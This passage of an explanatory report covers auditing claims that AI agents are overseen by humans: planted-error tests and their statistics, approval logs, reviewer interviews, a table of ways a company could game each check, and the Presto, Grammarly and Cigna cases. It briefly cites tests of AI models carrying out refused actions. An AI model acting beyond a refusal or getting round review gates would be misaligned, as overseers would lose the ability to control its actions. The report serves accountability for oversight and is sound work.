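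If an approval log consistently shows reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when unsure, even if the software requires approval for every material action. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established which patterns reliably indicate careful review, so any cut-off is a judgement for now.

### Plant known errors

In a **planted-error test**, an auditor mixes known bad actions in with real ones to see whether reviewers stop them. This is the most direct check on the reviewers, because the auditor knows in advance which requests should be refused.

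Airports have an established version of planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. The airport records whether the screener reacts, and the screener gets feedback that real work almost never provides, because real threats are so rare. Rarity also makes people worse at spotting threats, so the false ones both measure screeners' detection and help counter this effect.

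For an agent that pays invoices, the auditor might plant a duplicate invoice, one from a real supplier with changed bank details, or one with an extra zero in the amount. These should appear on the reviewer's usual screen at unpredictable times, and the software must block the payments even if the reviewer approves them. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries of what an action will do, which would show whether reviewers check the summary or just trust it.

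Where an auditor plants errors affects what the test measures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. That is the right measure of the whole system, but it may reveal little about the reviewers. If an automated checker blocks 89% of planted errors, the auditor needs to plant about 540 for 59 to reach a reviewer. The auditor can test reviewers directly by adding the errors after the automated check.

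The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If reviewers miss a share *m* of bad actions, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that they catch all *n* planted errors is:

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a true miss rate of 5%, reviewers would catch 58 in a row 5.1% of the time, and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. So 59 planted errors with none missed is the smallest test that lets an auditor say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Stronger claims need much longer tests:

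| Claim, with 95% confidence | Planted errors needed if reviewers miss none | If they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

A perfect score therefore doesn't mean the miss rate is zero. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that none of the three AI models they tested carried out a refused action in 100 attempts, but they report that the true rate for each could be as high as 3.7%.

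A failed test can also mislead, because a team that misses only 2% of bad actions would still miss at least one of 59 planted errors about 70% of the time. The auditor can decide beforehand to plant 93 errors and allow one miss, which raises that team's chance of passing from 30% to 44%. But extending the test after each miss until the team passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

If one request in a hundred is a planted error and a reviewer answers 40 requests a day, testing that reviewer on 59 planted errors takes about seven months. Ten reviewers could answer that many in three weeks, but the result would describe the team's average, which may hide one person who approves everything. Planting errors more often is quicker, but it also keeps reviewers more alert than they would be without the tests.

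The planted errors also have to vary. Everyone in Yan's experiment faced the same seven excessive actions, so the results are some evidence of how people handle those seven, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle others.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own. Ghanem defines a ratio that can reveal this. It divides the miss rate on the system's own mistakes by the miss rate on errors from an independent source. If a later audit finds that reviewers missed 15% of the agent's real mistakes but only 5% of the planted ones, the ratio is three. The reviewers may share the agent's blind spots, perhaps because they read its recommendation before forming a view, or the planted errors may have been too crude. In either case, the auditor shouldn't use the 5% to estimate how many of the agent's real mistakes reviewers miss.

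An auditor should report how often reviewers refuse harmless actions as well as how often they miss errors. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts screeners' decisions into four outcomes, because a screener can stop or clear a bag that is either dangerous or harmless. Judged by miss rate alone, a screener who stopped every bag would look perfect, even though the airport couldn't operate.

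### Reviewers who know about the tests

Reviewers will soon learn that the tests exist, if only because somebody tells them when they miss one. The fairest policy is probably to announce the tests but not their timing. Reviewers may then take more care, but the miss rate may rise again if the company stops planting errors after the audit, so the result holds only while the tests continue.

Reviewers who know about an evaluation may still be careless. Anthropic's 1,053 testers knew that someone was evaluating them and still approved most of the dangerous commands. A bigger risk is that reviewers learn to recognise the planted requests, for example because the fake invoices all come from unfamiliar suppliers. They could then score perfectly without reading any of the other requests.

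Punishing clerks for missed tests, for example by withholding a bonus, makes this worse because it gives them good reason to warn each other and to refuse anything unusual. Hsu and colleagues want such tests to come with labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. They leave open whether the results predict how people handle unusual cases in real work.

### Ask reviewers what a refusal costs them

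*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgement. An auditor can measure time from the records, but has to ask reviewers whether they feel safe saying no, because no log shows that.

Interviews are poor evidence of reviewers' accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. If asked whether they reviewed requests carefully, all or nearly all of them would have said yes.

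Auditors learn more when they ask reviewers about specific events and working conditions: when they last refused a request and what happened next, who can overrule them, whether their pay or ranking depends on speed, and what they do when fifty requests are left on a Friday afternoon. The auditor can check many of the answers against the log. If the log shows that a manager approved a payment an hour after a clerk refused it, the clerk has less authority than their job description gives them.

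To test training, the auditor can pick an old request and ask the reviewer to work through it aloud. A clerk who can't explain how they would notice a supplier's changed bank details isn't ready to approve payments, even if they have completed a training course. The auditor should hold these conversations without a manager present, and former reviewers may be the most candid.

### How a company could game each check

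| Check | How a company could game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Gate test | Give the test account stricter settings than the live one | Compare the settings, then repeat a harmless test on the live account |
| Approval records | Write or tidy up records afterwards | Start from records the company doesn't control, such as bank statements |
| Time per decision | Disable the "Approve" button for 30 seconds | Log which documents the reviewer opened |
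| Refusals and corrections | Set a quota, so that reviewers refuse harmless requests or fix commas | Read a sample of the refusals and edits |
| Planted errors | Use obvious errors, warn the reviewers or send the tests to the best ones | Let the auditor write the errors and choose when and to whom they go |
| Interviews | Coach the reviewers or choose who speaks | Pick names at random from the log and check the answers against it |

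Gaming one check rarely improves the results of the others. Making reviewers wait 30 seconds before they can decide will lengthen every decision, but it won't help them notice a duplicate invoice. If decisions suddenly take longer but reviewers catch no more planted errors than before, the auditor should ask what changed.

An independent assessor has less reason to make the tests easy. Hsu and colleagues propose a scheme in which a bank can test its own agent, but the highest level of assurance requires a qualified outsider to run the tests and sign the report. Who would qualify is still undecided. Even this assessor would need the bank's own approval logs to tell careful approvals from reflexive ones.

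## Checking marketing claims of human involvement from the outside

Most people who read that a product keeps "a human in the loop" have only the seller's wording, what they can observe as customers, and sometimes a legal right to ask for more. They will never see an approval log or get to plant an error to test whether the reviewer catches it. The evidence they have can be enough to disprove a claim, but it is rarely enough to confirm one.

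### Five questions

Suppose a company sells online shops an AI agent that answers their customers' emails and sends 50,000 replies a day. To understand a claim that people are involved, a shop owner needs to know who those people are, which actions they handle, what share of those actions they see, whether they see them before or after they take effect, and what they can change.

Three common phrases leave nearly all of this open. The table gives a weak arrangement that each could describe without being plainly untrue.

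| | "Human in the loop" | "Expert-reviewed" | "Human oversight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions? | Refunds that the agent itself marks as doubtful | The templates, not the replies | None in particular |
| What share? | One reply in a thousand | A sample from last spring | None, unless a customer complains |
| Before or after? | Before, unless nobody answers within ten minutes | Months before | After, in a weekly report |
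| By whom? | Whoever is on shift | A lawyer who has never worked in retail | A manager with other duties |
| With what power? | To refuse that one refund | To suggest changes | To switch off the whole agent |

"Human oversight" is the hardest of the three to contradict, because a manager who could switch off the agent oversees it in some sense. "Expert-reviewed" sounds more definite but doesn't specify what the expert reviewed.

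A seller who wanted customers to be able to check the claim could replace "Our agent keeps a human in the loop" with something like this:

> Before our agent sends an email offering a customer more than $50, one of our employees reads the email and the order, and can edit or block the email. If nobody answers, the email is not sent. From January to June, this applied to 4% of emails, or about 2,000 a day. Our employees changed or blocked 6% of those.

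A customer who received a $60 offer two seconds after complaining would have disproved the longer version of the claim, as would a former employee who could show that reviewers never saw the orders. Sellers may prefer the short version because there are fewer ways to disprove it. Even the longer version doesn't reveal how many bad emails the reviewers miss. To show that, the seller would have to publish the results of a planted-error test.

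### Counting reviewers and timing replies

If the seller claims that people review every reply, a shop owner can check whether it employs enough of them:

*seconds per reply = reviewers × hours worked × 3,600 ÷ replies*

If 20 reviewers work 7 hours a day, with no breaks or other tasks, they can spend an average of about 10 seconds on each of the day's 50,000 replies. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 150-word email takes about 38 seconds to read, not counting time to look at the order it concerns. The 20 reviewers could read at most 27% of the replies, and the seller would need about 75 people to read them all.

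An outsider will usually have to estimate these numbers. Sellers often advertise how many messages they handle, but the outsider may have to estimate the number of reviewers from job advertisements, former employees or the seller's own answer. In this example, the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion, because 60 reviewers would still have only 30 seconds for each reply. The most likely serious mistake is to overlook contractors, who may work in another country for a company with a different name.

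By the same calculation, the rewritten claim has a good chance of being true, because twenty people reviewing 2,000 emails a day would have more than four minutes for each. This shows that they could review the emails but doesn't confirm that they do.

Customers can also time the replies. If a 150-word answer arrives four seconds after the question, nobody read it before it went out, so a single such answer disproves a claim that people check every reply in advance. To test the weaker claim that people check most replies, a shop owner could send 20 ordinary questions at random times. If 15 answers came back within seconds, the claim would be hard to believe, because even if people checked half of all replies, there would be only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more unchecked ones.

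The owner can test a claim that a person approves large refunds by comparing how quickly the agent handles small and large requests, including some made at three in the morning. If the agent grants a $500 refund as quickly as it answers a question about opening hours, a person probably isn't approving it.

A slow reply proves much less, because software can add a delay. Timing is also a poor test when the person's task is very short, since someone can check a fast-food order while the customer is still at the window.

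### People hidden behind automation

Presto Automation, a Californian company, had people doing almost exactly that, but told investors that its software did the work. Its product, Presto Voice, took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) describes how the product worked.

Restaurants began using the first version built on Presto's own technology in September 2022. The software turned the customer's speech into text, workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. Yet in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of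 orders.

Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates of 95% or more, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If workers abroad entered all 100 of a restaurant's orders and the restaurant's own staff stepped in on five, Presto would have reported 95%, even though people were involved in every order. A stock analyst who followed the company thought the rate covered any human intervention, and didn't learn how much the product relied on people until he read a November 2023 filing.

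Asking Presto in writing "intervention by whom?" might have exposed this earlier. Presto's executives knew the term was a problem. According to the SEC, one objected in January 2023 that investors were not being told the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Others debated which term to use with customers. The company corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

By the five questions, Presto's workers were more involved than many advertised reviewers, because they handled each order before it reached the kitchen and decided what went into it. Presto was presenting itself to investors as an AI company with room to grow, so it had a reason to hide them. A seller of medical advice might have a reason to exaggerate its doctors' role. Buyers should therefore ask the same questions when a company claims that no people are involved.

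Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to commit further violations but imposed no fine, citing among other things the company's finances and cooperation. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, calls this a "non-monetary settlement". Nasdaq had already delisted the company. According to a Presto press release (2025), an investor group bought the company's assets, and the business continues under private ownership as Presto Phoenix.

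The seller may not know how much its product relies on people. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on another company's technology, and the SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help that technology needed. Presto had also passed on the supplier's performance figures without checking them. A buyer should ask who measured a figure and what it counts. It also helps to ask how many reviewers were on duty last Tuesday, how many actions they handled, and what the software does when none of them answers. A refusal to answer is also informative. It is best to get the answers in writing, because a salesperson can later deny a remark made on the phone.

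### Experts who say nobody asked them

A claim that names the reviewer is unusually easy to check, because anyone can ask that person. In August 2025, the writing app Grammarly launched Expert Review, a tool for paying customers. Investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, over the tool on 11 March 2026.

According to Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Grammarly's tool showed customers the messages "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". It put her name next to comments on their text, such as "Sharpen the opening". It also used other names, including those of the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Angwin alleges that Grammarly did not ask for her consent or tell her it was using her name. She found out from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, who had discovered that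 the tool was using his name too.

Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that the tool's feedback came from AI, that none of the people listed appear to have given permission, and that Grammarly has withdrawn the tool. The speed of the comments, which the complaint describes as "real-time", was a clue for customers, because Stephen King could not have read thousands of people's drafts as they typed.

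The lawsuit may never settle whether Grammarly misled its customers. Angwin is suing over the commercial use of people's names without their consent, and she seeks to represent the people named, not the subscribers. She alleges that Grammarly designed the tool so that customers would believe the experts were giving feedback, or were at least associated with it, but a court could rule in her favour without deciding whether anyone believed that. Grammarly could also point out that customers who clicked on a comment saw that the suggestion was "inspired" by the expert, a weaker claim than "reviewed".

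Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John Koeltl in New York. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of the allegations yet.

### Rights to see more

People affected by a decision can sometimes demand evidence from the company that made it. In the EU and Britain, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and it normally has a month to respond. A rejected job applicant could ask for their score, any notes a recruiter made, and the times anyone opened the application. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to know when and why someone consulted their data, though usually not which employee. British courts can take that ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

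If the log shows that nobody opened the application between the scoring and the rejection, the applicant has good evidence that no person considered it. The evidence is weaker if a recruiter opened the file for two seconds, and there may be none if the employer kept no log. Each applicant sees only their own data, but fifty rejected applicants who compared answers could learn much more about the employer's usual practice.

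A shop that buys the email agent has no such right unless the agent handles the shop owner's own data, so the shop should negotiate one. The contract could repeat the seller's specific claim and entitle the shop to inspect approval records and run planted-error tests, as an auditor could. It could also require the seller to give notice before cutting the number of reviewers or raising the $50 threshold, and let the shop leave without penalty if the claim is false.

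Small customers usually have to accept the seller's standard contract, which may offer a certificate instead of an inspection. They can still ask the seller to add a sentence describing what its reviewers do. If the seller advertises human review but won't promise it in the contract, the customer has reason to doubt the claim.

### What it takes to find out in court

Two lawsuits against Cigna, an American health insurer, centre on a promise in the small print of its policies. Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to pick out bills for treatments that didn't match the diagnoses its policies cover. The plaintiffs in the Californian suit, filed in July 2023, allege that the policies promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, but that Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches without opening patients' files. They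 allege that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that pace, all 300,000 denials would have taken 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, the work of about 34 doctors working seven hours every weekday for the two months. The number of doctors who signed the denials and the hours they spent would therefore be strong evidence for one side or the other.

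Cigna disputes the allegations. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered treatments and sends mismatches to medical directors. According to Cigna, the directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and approve the denial if they agree with it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

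Cigna's account would do well on all five questions, because in it a doctor with the power to disagree sees every mismatch before Cigna denies the claim. But the two sides dispute whether the doctors gave each case any thought, so anyone who gets good answers to the five questions should also ask how long a review takes and what the reviewer reads.

In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that Cigna could not read a plan that promises a decision by a medical director as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court ruled on what the plan's promise means. It did not find that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button, because courts assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are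 true.

The ruling also shows how little patients can see of how their claims were handled. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lost the right to sue over PxDx because the evidence indicated that it had never processed their claims. A Cigna medical officer said under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

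Court disclosure can reach evidence that customers can't, because each side must give the other relevant documents and make witnesses available for questioning. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses and planned to question its remaining company representative in October. The case shares witnesses with the other lawsuit, *Snyder*, which is under way in Connecticut, so that each witness has to testify only once.

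As of that filing, the court had not decided whether the Californian plaintiffs could represent other patients. The two sides had proposed 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' arguments on that question and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. The trial date was 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. Neither side has yet had to prove at trial how long the doctors spent on each claim. If the case settles, the public might never find out, because documents that one side gives the other don't automatically become public.

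### Who has to prove an advertising claim

American advertising law requires sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead.

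A claim can also be unlawful because it is unsubstantiated, which means the seller had no reasonable basis for it when the advertisement ran. This rule is important for claims of human involvement because outsiders can rarely prove them false. If a seller advertises that experts check every reply, the FTC can ask for the evidence, and the claim is unlawful if the seller had none.

Vague wording only partly protects a seller. If reasonable customers could understand an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the FTC can hold the seller responsible for the false one. This might apply to a seller whose "human in the loop" only labels training data, if customers reasonably think that a person approves the agent's emails. General boasts such as "oversight you can trust" are safer, because customers don't take them as statements of fact.

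The FTC has applied these rules to exaggerated claims about AI in a group of cases it called Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and that it employed no lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to a proposed settlement that would require it to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers, and stop claiming that its product could replace a professional service unless it had evidence. None of the five cases the FTC announced or described concerned an overstated human reviewer, so it is less clear how strictly the agency would treat such a claim. The same principle should apply, since a company with no record of its experts' work would have little evidence to show an investigator.

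Customers can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the law it enforces. They have to rely on state laws, such as California's law against unfair business practices, which the plaintiffs in the California Cigna suit invoked. Investors have separate protections, which the SEC enforced against Presto. The SEC needed to show only carelessness to establish one of the violations it found.

The closest EU equivalent is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading statements to consumers. Member states must let courts or regulators demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't provide enough. Britain has similar consumer rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, under which the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The British advertising code requires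 advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. A business that buys an agent has less protection under these consumer rules, which is another reason to put the claim in the contract.

Sellers of recruitment software rely on their customers to supply the human. A seller may advertise that its scores only support a recruiter's decision, but it can't make the recruiter read the applications. The ICO found that recruiters often didn't read them, and noted that many developers had never designed or marketed their tools to make decisions. It now expects developers to review whether the design and marketing of their tools support meaningful human involvement, and suggests that they may need to give customers new guidance. This expectation is not a ruling against any seller. A more careful seller could advertise what its software enforces, for example that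 nobody can reject a candidate without opening the application, without promising how carefully the recruiter will read it.

### Claims that no outsider can settle

If a well-staffed seller says that people check every reply, and its replies take several minutes, the claim may be true. But the reviewers may also approve everything, or software may delay the replies. A customer can't tell which is happening by timing replies or estimating the size of the seller's staff.

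Claims about rare events are even harder to check. If a company says that a person approves any deletion of a customer's account history, an outsider can't safely trigger enough deletions to find out. Even a claim this specific may be impossible to check without the company's help. Former employees are sometimes the only other source, and they can speak only about the time they worked there.

Government promises about weapons are the hardest to check, because nobody outside the armed forces can time a response or count the officers on duty, and advertising law doesn't apply. China's account of the Shenzhen talks, for example, calls for AI to remain "always under human control". An outsider can point out which of the five questions this leaves unanswered, but can't test whether it is true.
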